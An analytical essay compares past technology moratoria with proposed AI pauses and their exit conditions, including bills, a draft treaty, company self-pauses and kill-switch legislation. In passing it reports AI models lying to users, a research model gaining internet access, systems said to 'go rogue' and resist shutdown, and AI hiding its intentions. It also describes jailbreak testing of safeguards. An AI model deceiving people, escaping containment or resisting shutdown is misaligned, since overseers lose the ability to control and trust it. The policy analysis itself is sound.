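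Burr and Montford (2003) attribute the end of the moratorium to pressure for testing on both sides. The Soviet Union resumed in September 1961, and the United States followed two weeks later. That October the Soviet Union set off the largest bomb ever exploded. According to the Atomic Archive's *Limited Test Ban Treaty*, the new tests spread fallout, and public alarm about it pushed governments into serious negotiations. The treaty of 1963 therefore owed more to the moratorium's collapse than to its success. It banned tests in the air, in space and under water but allowed them underground, where the superpowers carried out hundreds more. This made it narrower than the moratorium, which had covered all tests.

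The American nuclear test moratorium of 1992 turned out very differently. In an election year, Democrats in Congress attached it to a bill that funded a particle accelerator in Texas, President George H. W. Bush's home state. Bush signed the bill reluctantly (Cornwell, 1992, *Bush signs nuclear test moratorium*), and Congress cancelled the accelerator a year later. The moratorium stopped testing for nine months, then allowed the government up to 15 tests before 30 September 1996. After that, a full ban would begin unless another country tested.

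The United States never carried out any of the 15 tests. In *The President's Radio Address*, Clinton (1993) accepted that more tests could make American weapons somewhat safer and more reliable. But he judged that they would lead other countries to test too, so he extended the moratorium for at least another 15 months, "as long as no other nation tests". China tested that October. Clinton responded by ordering the Energy Department to prepare for tests the following year, but left himself several grounds for deciding against them (Public Papers of the Presidents, 1993). He later extended the moratorium again.

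The legal ban has ended under its own terms. The statute forbids American tests after September 1996 only until a foreign state conducts one, and India and Pakistan both did so in 1998. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Nuclear Weapons Tests* (2025) quotes this clause and notes that each later president has still kept to the moratorium. They have done so even though the Senate voted 51 to 48 in 1999 against the treaty that would have banned all tests.

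The US moratorium on nuclear testing has lasted partly because the government found a substitute. Since 1993 it has checked its weapons with computer models and with small experiments that stop short of a self-sustaining chain reaction. In 2024 the official in charge of the programme saw "no technical reasons" to test. The moratorium has also been easier to keep because the United States had already carried out more tests than any other country, 1,054 by its own count, so a general return to testing would probably help its rivals catch up.

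The moratorium on explosive nuclear tests is under more strain now than at any time since the 1990s. In October 2025 Trump announced on social media that he had ordered tests "on an equal basis" with other countries. According to an article from the Hoover Institution, later events suggest he meant tests like those that American officials think Russia and China carry out, which would be very small, if they happen at all. All three governments suspect one another of such tests, according to Deep Cuts' *Preserving the Moratorium on Explosive Nuclear Weapons Tests* (2026). In September 2026 NNSA (2026), the agency that maintains American warheads, announced an underground explosion in Nevada, but it used chemical explosives and was meant to improve the detection of small nuclear tests.

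A related treaty lost its time limit. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970, required its members to meet after 25 years and decide whether to extend it indefinitely or for one or more fixed periods. It did not list letting the treaty end as an option. In May 1995 the members extended it indefinitely, without a formal vote because a clear majority already supported doing so. According to the Arms Control Association, American support for a complete test ban was crucial to that result. An AI treaty with a renewal conference could become permanent in the same way.

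### Conditions that somebody else had to meet

The whaling moratorium has a review date but no expiry date. The International Whaling Commission, through which governments regulate whaling, set commercial catch limits at zero for the 1986 season "and thereafter" in its *Amendments to the Schedule of the International Convention*. The Commission was to assess the effect on whale numbers and consider other limits by 1990 at the latest. Its *Resolution on the Revised Management Scheme* (1994) attributes the moratorium to defects in the old rules for setting quotas. If so, better rules should have allowed some whaling to resume.

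Scientists more or less met the original condition within a decade by producing better rules, a cautious method for calculating how many whales hunters could safely take from each population. The Commission hesitated to adopt the method, and the chair of its scientific committee resigned in protest in 1993. It accepted the method in 1994 but set a second condition, refusing to use it until members also agreed on a scheme for inspectors and observers. Those talks reached an impasse in 2007, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 23–27 September 2024* (2024).

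Some governments probably never wanted an agreement. By the 1990s many people in countries such as Australia and Britain objected to killing any whales, an objection that a safe quota would not address. Conservationists also have a reasonable case for keeping the ban. One campaigner quoted in Mongabay's *Global moratorium on whaling a defining moment turns 40* (2026) credits the ban with saving the great whales from extinction, though whaling was already declining by the 1970s because so few whales were left.

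The voting rule favours the status quo. Changing the catch limits takes three-quarters of the votes, so the whaling nations, which could not stop the moratorium once it had that majority, would now need the same majority to lift it. In 2024 members backed the moratorium by 37 votes to 12, according to the Environmental Investigation Agency's *IWC affirms ongoing support for the global moratorium on commercial whaling*. If the same 49 countries had voted on lifting it, 13 of them could have kept it in force.

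Countries that were determined to hunt whales found ways around the ban. Norway objected in 1982, so the moratorium does not bind it. Iceland left the Commission in 1992 and rejoined ten years later with an objection of its own. Japan hunted under an exception for scientific research until 2019, when it left the Commission. These exits and exemptions made the ban easier to keep, because the countries with the strongest reasons to vote against it no longer had a vote or no longer needed one. An AI treaty could develop the same way, with a secure majority for the pause among its members and the most determined developers outside it.

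Another attempt to reopen the question failed in October 2026. Antigua and Barbuda had proposed a resolution on the "sustainable use" of whales that offered a path back to commercial hunting, but it was withdrawn on the last day of the Commission's meeting (Alberts, 2026, *International Whaling Commission rejects push to revive commercial whaling*).

Since 1976 California has barred new nuclear plants until federal authorities approve a technology for reprocessing spent fuel and someone demonstrates a way to dispose of the most dangerous waste, according to a California Senate committee analysis. Congress chose a site for the waste in Nevada in 1987, but Nevada fought the plan and the Obama administration dropped it. Californians who want reactors therefore have to wait for the federal government to find a state willing to take the waste, and opponents of new reactors have no reason to help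 with the search. One campaign group, quoted in Sierra Daily News' *Committee to Bridge the Gap Supports California Nuclear Moratorium*, thinks the country is no closer to a solution than it was 50 years ago.

Legislators could repeal the law without waiting, and some have been trying since 2008, according to the Washington Examiner's *Nearly 50-year-old law hamstrings nuclear energy in California*. A bill to amend the conditions died in January 2026 without a committee hearing (LegiScan, *CA AB305*, 2025). In August the legislature passed a bill that only commissions a study of partly lifting the ban, according to Penn's *Why California Is Reconsidering Its Decision to Shun Nuclear Power* (2026). Penn finds that legislators now worry less about waste than about meeting the state's clean electricity target.

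For most of its 50 years, California's ban on new nuclear plants made little difference. Ralph Cavanagh, an environmental lawyer who helped negotiate the closure of the state's last nuclear plant, says in Insurance Journal's *California Is Reconsidering Nuclear Energy After 50-Year Ban* (2026) that no Californian utility has had "the slightest interest" in building more. Demand for electricity is now rising, partly because of data centres. Wisconsin and Kentucky had already repealed similar bans in the 2010s. New Jersey lifted what it called a "de facto moratorium" in April 2026, and its governor linked the decision to high electricity bills, according to Bloomberg Government's *NJ Opens Door to Nuclear, as NY Lawmakers Weigh Hitting Pause* (2026).

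### Germany's reactors and edited embryos

Barnett also cited Germany as an example of a short pause that became permanent. On 14 March 2011, three days after the earthquake that wrecked the Fukushima plant in Japan, Chancellor Angela Merkel suspended a recent law that let German reactors run longer. A day later the government ordered the oldest reactors to shut down for three months of safety checks. Before the three months ended, it decided they would never restart. On 30 June the parliament voted 513 to 79 to close every reactor by 2022, and the last three shut in April 2023, a few months late because of a gas shortage.

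The three-month length of the moratorium mattered less than it seems, because an earlier government had already legislated to phase out nuclear power in 2002 and the law that Merkel suspended was only a few months old. The moratorium returned Germany to a policy that most voters already supported. It also shows that companies with a lot of money at stake can lose. The power companies wanted to keep running plants they had already paid for, but they eventually got about €2.4 billion in compensation and did not get the reactors back. The pause still had some effect, because after three months with the reactors off, the government would have been blamed for switching them back on.

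The condition on human germline editing most closely matches the one in the superintelligence statement that Hinton and Bengio support. Scientists at an international summit in December 2015 called it irresponsible to create babies from edited embryos until researchers had resolved the safety questions and there was broad agreement in society. Many countries had already banned the practice. Nobody has settled who would measure that agreement, and eleven years later no government has declared that it exists.

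In 2018 a Chinese scientist, He Jiankui, broke the ban by editing embryos and announced the birth of twin girls. A court sent him to prison for three years, and China tightened its laws. His breach strengthened the moratorium, unlike the Soviet nuclear tests of 1961, which ended the moratorium on testing. This seems to be because each superpower had stopped testing only because the other had, whereas British doctors do not need to edit embryos because somebody in China did. An AI pause would be closer to the test moratorium in this respect, at least between countries that see AI as a source of military power.

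The American restriction on germline editing is formally temporary because it is a clause in the annual budget. Since 2015 it has stopped the drug regulator from considering any trial that would use edited embryos to start a pregnancy. In 2019 a House subcommittee dropped the clause from its draft, and the full committee put it back within weeks. At least two American start-ups announced in 2025 that they wanted to work on embryo editing, so the clause may soon have better-funded opponents.

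### How much policing the lasting bans needed

None of the five lasting bans depends on inspectors who can enter private buildings at will. Nobody can build a nuclear power station in California in secret, and the German government had already licensed every reactor it closed. The American government imposed the test moratorium on itself, and other countries can detect explosions with seismometers.

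Whaling is harder to monitor because it happens at sea, but the ships are large and have to land the meat somewhere. The Commission can't enforce the ban, so it relies on diplomatic pressure and occasional lawsuits, such as the one Australia won against Japan's Antarctic hunt at the International Court of Justice in 2014. The inspection scheme that the talks broke down over would have policed legal whaling, so keeping the ban took less supervision than lifting it would have.

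Germline editing is the easiest of the five to hide. He Jiankui worked in secret for more than a year, and the world found out mainly because he wanted credit. The ban holds because few doctors would risk their licences to edit embryos and few parents have needed them to, since parents can usually avoid passing on a disease by screening embryos.

Computation is easier to hide than a reactor, and far more people want it than want edited embryos. A long AI pause that relied on inspectors in data centres would therefore have no precedent among these five bans. This is a reason to doubt that a pause would last as long as they have or intrude as little on ordinary life.

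### What separates the bans that ended

Fixed end dates don't explain which bans ended. The annual clause banning offshore drilling eventually lapsed, but the two shortest promised terms in the table, Germany's three months and America's nine, both led to bans that have lasted. California banned human cloning for five years in 1997 and made the ban permanent in 2002. Sponsors may be most likely to offer a short ban when they expect opposition, which would make end dates look less effective than they are.

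Commercial demand is a slightly better predictor of which bans ended. Oil and seed companies had a lot to gain from the end of their bans, and those bans were lifted. The bans on whaling and on new reactors in California lasted, but whaling was in decline and California's utilities did not want reactors. There are exceptions, since Germany's ban held despite opposition from its power companies, and the two bans on biological research ended with almost no commercial pressure.

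Moral objection seems to matter more than either. A better laboratory can satisfy people who worry that a microbe might escape, but many opponents of germline editing would object even if it were perfectly safe, and people who think killing whales is wrong would object however well the quota was set. Both kinds of people often support the same ban. The whaling dispute was at first about whale numbers, but the moral objection became the main issue while scientists were still counting whales.

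The bans that ended differed most clearly from those that lasted in whether somebody had the job of writing replacement rules and finished it. Leaving out the moratorium that collapsed, this happened in three of the four bans that ended and none of the five that lasted. If finishing the rules were unrelated to whether a ban ended, all three cases would fall among the four that ended about once in 21 times by chance. Commercial demand was strong in two of the bans that ended and one that lasted, and chance would link it to bans ending at least this closely about 40% of the time.

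The one-in-21 chance of a match this good by luck is weaker evidence than it appears, because the explanation was the best of several tried on the same nine cases. The causation may also run the other way, since governments that want a ban to end have a reason to finish the rules. Three of the five lasting bans concern nuclear technology, so they are hardly independent. All nine cases were well known enough to be written about, which probably leaves out many little-known moratoria that ended on time. The result also depends on how the European ban is classified. If cultivation in Europe counts for more than imports, the ban belongs with those that lasted, and the chance of a match this good by luck rises to nearly one in four.

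## How would the AI pauses now proposed end?

Most of the technology bans that ended did so after somebody wrote the rules that replaced them. Several of the proposed AI pauses would also end only when legislators, regulators or scientists had produced new laws, rules or evidence.

### Two bills in Congress

Sanders's Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act (S. 4214) would halt the construction and upgrading of AI data centres, including projects already under way, but it would not stop anyone from training models on the computers they already have. The U.S. Senate text covers any site where people develop or run AI models at scale. It also covers sites that can draw more than 20 megawatts and have the dense power supply or liquid cooling that AI hardware tends to need.

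Building could resume only after Congress passed laws that met a list of aims. The federal government would have to approve AI products before their release, and workers would have to share in the wealth AI creates. New data centres could not raise consumers' electricity bills, worsen climate change or receive subsidies. Communities would get a veto over local projects, and the jobs would have to be union jobs. One of the laws would also have to expressly end the moratorium.

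The list is less strict than it looks, because one Congress cannot bind the next. In practice the moratorium would end by repeal, like any ordinary statute, and a later Congress that wanted more data centres could repeal it in a single sentence without enacting anything on the list. The list is mainly useful to the bill's supporters as a set of demands to make in exchange for repeal.

Other parts of S. 4214 could outlast the moratorium. The energy secretary would publish a quarterly report on each AI data centre, covering details such as its noise level, and could issue subpoenas and inspect sites to verify the information. The commerce secretary would have to block exports of chips and computers for large-scale AI use to any country without comparable laws. Few countries, if any, would qualify at first. Neither provision has an end date, and the export ban would depend on whether other countries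 passed such laws, so it could continue after construction resumed in the United States.

The bill went to the Senate Commerce Committee in March 2026 and was still there in June. It is not expected to pass, and if it doesn't, it will expire when the present Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Sanders and Casar introduced on 23 September, would restrict training itself. According to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026), the pause would start at once and cover systems whose training takes 10^25 or more operations. The pause would end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. A licensing system would then replace the pause. Companies would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. According to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban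 proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), they would also have to submit plans before development and get approval before public release.

Hardly any government department is ever fully staffed, so somebody would have to decide how many vacancies were acceptable. The Senate must confirm the president's nominee to head a cabinet department, so senators who dislike AI could prolong the pause by refusing to confirm anyone. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which Congress created in 2010, had similar trouble. Part of its authority depended on having a director, and senators who wanted a weaker bureau refused to confirm one until 2013, although President Obama installed one without their approval in 2012. A president who wanted to end the pause could fill the posts quickly and have the department issue minimal rules. The AI companies would help, since they, unlike most industries, would want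 their regulator to open as soon as possible.

How much the end of the pause would matter depends on how broadly the accompanying permanent ban defines superintelligence. The summary by Sanders and Casar includes systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that somebody could easily modify to do so. Stan describes the bill's definition much more narrowly, as a system that beats humans in most domains or tasks. The best current models already match skilled people at a wide range of mental work, so under the broader wording a strict regulator could find that many of the systems held back by the pause were permanently illegal.

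Roll Call reports that the bill also bans systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", which include the capacity to deceive humans or to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. Developers have not managed to stop their current models from lying to users, so this clause could rule out many systems. Even if the pause ended on time, companies might still be unable to train the models they had planned. Casar said the bill would not pause all AI and spoke hopefully about medical breakthroughs.

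Sanders's bill to ban artificial superintelligence had no number when its sponsors unveiled it. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, thought it unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress. Several employees of leading AI companies endorsed it, but some people in the industry objected to a compulsory American pause without an international agreement. Trump told the United Nations that week that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI. Sanders plans to introduce a version of the bill in 2027, when Democrats will control Congress but Trump will still be able to veto it.

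### From six months to scientific consensus

The open letter of March 2023 came closest to proposing a pause of a definite length, calling for "at least 6 months". Its signatories wanted laboratories not to train anything more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. The pause was to be public and verifiable and to include "all key actors". If the laboratories did not agree quickly, governments were to impose a moratorium. The laboratories and outside experts were to use the time to write shared safety rules.

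The 2023 open letter "Pause Giant AI Experiments" called for a pause of at least six months, but none of the leading laboratories complied. If they had, any of them could have resumed after six months without permission, because the letter named nobody who could extend the pause. The 2025 "Statement on Superintelligence" sets no time limit. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and controllably, and strong public support.

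Ending the ban requires scientific consensus and public support at the same time, so either scientists or the public could keep it in place. Public support is easier to measure, since a government could hold a referendum or commission polls, but it can change quickly. In September 2026, after a summer of incidents with "rogue" AI systems, half of American adults wanted AI development paused, according to a poll cited in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (Frazier and Klaassen, 2026). Similar incidents could undo public support for ending the ban after scientists had reached consensus.

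The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a California research group that has warned for many years that superintelligence could kill everyone, has tried to turn the statement into a treaty. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by four of its staff (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), contains a full draft. The treaty would forbid any training run above 10^24 operations, a tenth of the threshold in the Sanders and Casar bill, and would require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. DeepSeek-R1, a well-known Chinese model, took about 4 × 10^24 operations to train, which is below the bill's limit but above the treaty's.

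The treaty would have unlimited duration, and Scher and colleagues expect that the halt might last for decades. They name three conditions for ending it. Scientists would need an established consensus that methods for aligning superintelligence (making it reliably pursue what people intend) work. Governments would need strong controls on the misuse and spread of AI. A cautious, globally monitored project to develop the technology would also have to exist, so ending the treaty would require a new international body.

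An Executive Council, with the United States and China as its first members, would govern the agreement. While they are the only members, either could presumably block any loosening. The council could also change the thresholds, and it might have to lower them, because better algorithms and data let developers build increasingly capable models with the same amount of computation. Scher and colleagues therefore also want to restrict some AI research, and they accept that those restrictions may grow.

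Enforcement would extend to fairly small groups of chips. Nobody could keep more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or their equivalent, outside a monitored facility, and 16 H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Inspectors would at first have continuous physical access to the chips in monitored facilities. Scher and colleagues concede that the agreement would create some openings for authoritarian government, although they think carrying on without it would create more.

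### What older treaties provide

Proposals for limiting AI have focused much more on the limits than on lifting them. Lennart Finke, a researcher at ETH Zürich, discusses how limits could be lifted in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026), a paper for a July workshop on AI governance. He assumes a cap on training compute like the one in the MIRI draft, with NATO's members and China as signatories and some weaker AI powers outside. The signatories could not switch off one another's computers, so they would comply mainly to protect their reputations. Finke expects them to end the agreement gradually, raising the cap each time a condition was met until it no longer restricted anyone.

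Finke examined the exit rules of earlier agreements on weapons and the environment, including:

- the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922;
- the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the later treaty that prohibits nuclear weapons outright;
- the American and Soviet treaties on missile defences and strategic arms (START);
- the Biological Weapons Convention;
- the Paris climate agreement and the two agreements that protect the ozone layer.

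None of the proposals includes criteria for deciding that the treaty has done its work and ending it for every country. They mostly deal with a government that wants to leave early.

The treaties' texts support this, with one qualification. Three of the agreements could end as a whole, though none of them had an ending that depended on success. START was to expire after 15 years unless the parties extended it. The Non-Proliferation Treaty would eventually have ended if its members had chosen a fixed extension in 1995 instead of an indefinite one. Any one country could end the Washington treaty, which limited the size and number of warships, for all its members by giving two years' notice. Governments have evidently been willing to write dates and notice periods into treaties, but have avoided including a test of whether the danger has passed.

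Finke gets several details wrong. A country must give three months' notice to leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty, not six. Finke says New START, the last treaty to limit American and Russian strategic weapons, was renewed a month before it was due to expire, but its extension took effect in 2021 with two days left. Finke's account of the Washington treaty is inconsistent, because it gives a minimum duration of about 14 years and then says Japan gave notice "at the end of the 24-year period". Japan gave notice in December 1934, and the treaty ended at the end of 1936, the earliest date it allowed.

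Only the mistake about Japan affects the argument. If no outside country could catch up, Finke would leave out the right to withdraw, partly because of the "relative success" of the Washington treaty. But that treaty had an unusually powerful exit clause. Japan used it at the first opportunity, then built battleships far above the old limit. If anything, the treaty's history suggests that one determined country can end a technology cap for everyone when the rules allow it.

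### Seven kinds of exit

Finke judges possible exit conditions by four tests. An accurate condition is met only when the danger has really fallen, even if companies try to satisfy it on paper or opponents try to prolong the pause. A verifiable condition leaves no doubt about whether it has been met. The other two tests are how much freedom a condition leaves each government and whether earlier treaties have successfully used something like it.

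Accuracy comes first in Finke's ranking, then national freedom, verifiability and precedent. The order assumes that governments fear AI about as much as they feared nuclear war in the 1960s, and that they also expect large economic gains from it. A government that doubted the danger would probably care more about its freedom to leave. These are the ratings for the seven kinds of condition:

| Kind of condition | Accuracy | National freedom | Verifiability | Precedent |
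|---|---|---|---|---|
| No condition at all | Medium | Low | High | Medium |
| Fixed time limit | Low | Medium | High | High |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | High | Low | Medium |
| No serious incidents involving AI | Medium | Medium | High | Low |
| A single worldwide AI project | Medium | Low | High | Low |
| Better preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Conditions to be written later | Not rated | High | Not rated | Medium |

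The ratings are one researcher's judgement, and a few are debatable. Finke rates the precedent for having no exit condition "low" in the text but "medium" in the table. International law lets the parties end a treaty with no exit condition if they all agree. It also lets a party leave if circumstances change radically in a way nobody foresaw. Finke's example is a country outside the agreement coming close to having more advanced AI than the members have.

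A fixed time limit is the easiest condition to check, but it expires on a set date regardless of how much danger remains. If developers expected the agreement to lapse, they could spend its last months preparing for a very large training run. They would also know exactly when to lobby against renewal.

Finke would let a country withdraw after extraordinary events on four months' notice, a figure based on how long data centres take to build. The country most likely to cause trouble is one outside the agreement that has just acquired enough chips to match the signatories and is starting to build a data centre for them. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, so a signatory that gave notice when the building work started would be free to resume at about the time the work finished. Nearly three-quarters of the 86 international agreements in an earlier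 study had longer notice periods.

A pause could end after a period in which AI caused no serious incidents. But somebody who wanted the pause to continue could cause an incident on purpose. One database attributed 211 of the 370 incidents it counted in 2025 to malicious people. A few years without serious incidents under a cap would also be weak evidence of what more powerful systems would do without one. Finke makes both points, so the "medium" rating for accuracy seems too high.

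Scher and colleagues' requirement for a global AI project has a different weakness. If the project could not start without a particular country, that country could keep the pause in force by refusing to join. Governments might also hesitate to create a body that could become more powerful than they are.

Only progress in preparedness gets a high rating for accuracy. Finke uses "preparedness" to mean safety research together with society's ability to cope with cyberattacks, unemployment and other effects of AI. The signatories could appoint a council of experts to estimate how likely AI is to cause human extinction over the next 25 years, with and without the agreement. Finke writes that the signatories would end the agreement if the risk were substantially lower with it than without it, but this must be the wrong way round.

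Governments might prefer to ask the experts narrower questions. They could require a mathematical proof that a system will not produce harmful output, though many developers think such proofs are hopeless for realistic systems. They could require a complete, understandable account of the features inside a model that produce its answers. Or they could pay skilled testers to try to break the system's safeguards, and lift the restriction if the testers failed.

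Such a result can be misleading. In one experiment that Finke cites, testers spent about 3,000 hours trying to get harmful answers out of a model with special protections, and none of them succeeded on all ten test questions. When the developers later opened a similar challenge to the public, several people succeeded on all ten within five days. Ending a pause after the private test would soon have looked premature, so a condition of this kind needs a rule for tightening the cap again.

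The remaining option is to impose the restriction now and write the exit test later. Finke takes the idea from the 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer, whose members promised research and cooperation, then agreed to binding cuts two years later in the Montreal Protocol. An AI agreement would reverse the order and put restrictions before research, because Finke thinks AI develops too fast for governments to do the research first.

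### Five years, then perhaps two more

Finke's own plan follows this last approach. The first agreement would run for five years, during which the signatories would set up an organisation to propose conditions for relaxing the pause. These conditions would have to address rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe harm to society, and the signatories themselves would then have to accept them. If they could not agree on any within five years, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it.

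The cap could therefore last at most seven years without an agreed exit test. Once the signatories accepted a test, the cap would stay until somebody passed it, which might take decades. But a government would have to consent to the test first, and it could still withdraw after extraordinary events.

Automatic expiry would help the governments that most wanted to resume. Such a government could reject every test the organisation proposed, refuse to extend the agreement and wait for it to end. To prevent this, the more cautious governments would have to offer a test that this government thought developers could pass reasonably soon. By contrast, the agreement in the MIRI draft would continue indefinitely, so governments that wanted to resume would have to bargain for the consent of the most cautious member of the council.

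Finke requires the signatories' consent because experts acting alone might write conditions that some governments found too lax and others too strict. If unanimity looked unlikely, the treaty could instead name a smaller group whose agreement would be enough. That would make a deadlock less likely, but countries outside the group would have to accept the conditions it approved.

Finke also points out that a compute cap would not stop progress, because algorithms and data would keep improving under it. Some of the benefits people fear losing would still arrive, and so would some of the risks. Finke thinks it possible to restrict dangerous abilities directly instead, such as a system's ability to copy itself without help, but calls this an unsolved problem. Such a limit might need no exit condition, since it would apply only to dangerous systems. But nobody yet knows how to define those abilities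 so that a determined company could not get around the limit. This is partly why Finke sees promise in exit conditions on a limit that is easier to verify, such as a compute cap.

### Pauses that companies imposed on themselves

While governments were debating, two AI companies paused parts of their own work in 2026. Senator Bernie Sanders's office had collected the companies' earlier promises. OpenAI had said it would "halt further development" if its systems outgrew its ability to run them safely, and Anthropic had promised in 2023 to "pause the scaling" of its models in a similar case. In early September, Sanders's office complained that neither company had taken meaningful steps to keep these promises.

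That was a little harsh on OpenAI, which had announced a two-week pause in August, according to Axios. The pause covered some reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results. On 20 September, after one of its research models gained limited access to the internet, OpenAI paused a wider range of work, suspending training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October. *Managing frontier AI risk* (OpenAI, 2026) describes the precautions that remain. Frontier training now runs without live internet access, and a central system can cut off a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

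Anthropic's pauses were still in force in early December. On 30 November, Dario Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company would delay the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, until January. The delay was meant to give staff time to improve security and alignment, and no incident had prompted it. Anthropic has also stopped releasing new frontier models to the general public until its filters against misuse improve, and it has set no date for resuming. As an experiment, the company will also wait 14 days before it uses each new frontier model to develop more capable ones.

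OpenAI's September pause followed a specific failure, and the company could end it without anyone's permission. In that respect it resembles the biologists' pause of 1974 more than it resembles any of the bills. It is weak evidence about what a law would do, because a company that loses money and competitive position every day it pauses has good reason to keep the pause short. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that Anthropic's training delay would postpone dangerous AI abilities by a median of two or three days.

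### Emergency powers to shut down a model

Lieu and Moran's AI Kill Switch Act would work on a smaller scale than a general pause. Developers of the most powerful systems would have to keep the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut them down. The Department of Homeland Security could order them to use it after consulting the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence. According to Tom's Hardware's *Kill switches for most powerful AI models proposed by Bipartisan bill*, the bill covers companies that earn at least $500 million a year from such a model. Fines for defying an order could reach $20 million a day, so a company at the revenue threshold could owe a year's revenue from the model after 25 days.

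Accounts differ on what would trigger an order. *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026), from Rep. Ted Lieu's office, describes systems that "could cause" catastrophic harm, while Tom's Hardware describes an order that follows when a deployed model causes it. Officials would rarely use a power that required a catastrophe first, but a power based on predicted harm could apply to almost any leading model, and the order might last as long as somebody in the department still believed the prediction.

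California has moved in the same direction. In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a bill that contained a kill switch. In September 2026, amid alarm over rogue AI incidents, he ordered state agencies to draft new safety rules and revived the kill switch idea, according to *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* (Kuang, 2026). Two months later he presented an expert panel's recommendations, which included a way to halt dangerous releases, according to *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (Johnson, 2026). None of the state or federal proposals had become law by 23 November, according to the Bureau of AI.

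In *The Emergency Need to Limit Emergency Powers*, a post for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, the legal scholar Kevin Frazier (2026) warned that fear of catastrophic AI could make it normal for officials to invoke emergency powers before any emergency has occurred. That would be a change, because most past emergencies began with an event, such as a bombing or an epidemic, and people could at least argue about when it was over. If officials declare an emergency because of a forecast, opponents who want the power withdrawn can't argue that the event has ended.

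Frazier and Klaassen objected that nobody had clearly settled who would trigger a kill switch, what it would shut off and when its use would be justified. These questions concern the start of a shutdown, but its end deserves as much attention because an official who lifts a restriction risks considerable blame.

Rep. Ted Lieu says the bill is needed because powerful AI systems can "go rogue" and resist human intervention. A supporter quoted by his office adds that no law guarantees that a company can shut down a model that malfunctions or escapes control. Supporters also think it is wiser to create the power now than after a disaster, when legislators would be frightened and in a hurry. Another supporter compares the shutdown switch to brakes and expects customers to trust AI with more important work if they know somebody can stop it.

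The bill's duty to build a working off switch is an ordinary safety rule, like a requirement for fire exits, and Frazier's warning hardly applies to it. But the authority to order the switch's use is an emergency power and needs the usual limits. The government may already be acting without those limits. Lieu cited recent White House clampdowns on models from OpenAI and Anthropic over possible security risks. If Congress wrote it carefully, a law with a defined trigger and required consultation could restrain officials more than the present arrangement does.

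A commentary in CyberScoop objects to the remote switch because banks, power grids and water systems are starting to depend on AI agents, and the switch would give attackers a way to disable all of them at once. Foreign governments might also avoid American AI if Washington could turn it off. The objection seems stronger against switching off a widely used model than against halting the training of a new one, which nobody depends on yet.

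### How the exit rules compare

A shutdown power would remain in law between uses, so it has no end to compare with those of the pauses. The pauses differ most in what happens if nobody acts. The ones Sanders and the MIRI researchers drafted would continue, which favours whoever is content to wait. Finke's would lapse unless governments agreed on a way out, and the companies can end theirs at will. Nearly all the formal proposals would leave some authority in place after the pause ended.

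| Pause or ban | What would end it | If nobody acts | Who decides | What would remain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open letter, 2023 | At least six months; no maximum | Laboratories may resume after six months | Laboratories, or governments if they refuse | Shared safety rules |
| Superintelligence statement, 2025 | Scientific consensus and strong public support | Continues | Nobody named | Nothing specified |
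| S. 4214, on data centres | Laws with the listed contents, one of which ends it | Continues | Congress and the president | Inspection powers and export controls |
| Sanders and Casar's pause | A fully staffed department with clear rules | Continues | The new department, which needs the president and Senate to fill its top post | Department of Artificial Intelligence |
| Sanders and Casar's superintelligence ban | Nothing short of repeal | Continues | Congress and the president | Department of Artificial Intelligence |
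| Scher and colleagues' treaty | Consensus on alignment, controls on misuse, and a monitored global project | Continues | Executive Council, at first the United States and China | The global project |
| Finke's plan | An agreed test, once somebody passes it | Lapses after five years, or seven if extended; continues once a test is agreed | Signatories agree the test; a new organisation judges it | The new organisation |
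| OpenAI's September pause | The company's decision; ended after 11 days | No fixed rule | OpenAI | Internal halt system |
| Anthropic's training delay | At least six weeks, until January 2027 | No fixed rule | Anthropic | Nothing specified |
| Anthropic's release pause | Better filters against misuse | Continues | Anthropic | The filters |

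## Would an AI pause last too long or end too soon?

Most of the pauses that legislators and researchers have drafted would continue if nobody acted, but some AI companies, voters and rival governments would try to prolong a pause and others would try to break it. Both groups could often cite the same facts. For instance, if training a powerful system becomes cheaper every year, governments must either inspect more and more computers or accept that the pause is failing.

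### Barnett's case that a pause would drag on

Matthew Barnett's 2023 argument that a pause would last too long is still the fullest. He estimated a 10% to 50% chance that society would impose legal restrictions that delayed the spread of advanced AI by more than ten years compared with laissez-faire. The restrictions would have no fixed, predictable end date, though they need not last forever. He defined advanced AI as systems that could do nearly all human intellectual work at a running cost below $25 an hour.

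This estimate is the chance that a long ban happens at all, which is lower than the chance that a pause, once begun, becomes one. If a legal pause had a 50% chance of happening, and every long ban began as a pause, his range would imply a 20% to 100% chance that a pause becomes a long ban. He also counted only restrictions that work, so a ban that stayed in force while another country built advanced AI would not qualify. The range is very wide and was his personal judgement.

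Many researchers worry that an AI system could hide its intentions even under close examination. Barnett knew of no way to prove strictly that a new system would not do this, so he expected governments to extend a temporary pause by default. If they demanded proof before allowing development to resume, he doubted that companies could supply it in six months, or even in decades.

How long a pause lasts depends a lot on what "prove" means. An airliner's makers present evidence that it is safe, not a mathematical proof, and a regulator decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. A pause that required this kind of evidence could end much sooner than one that required mathematical proof.

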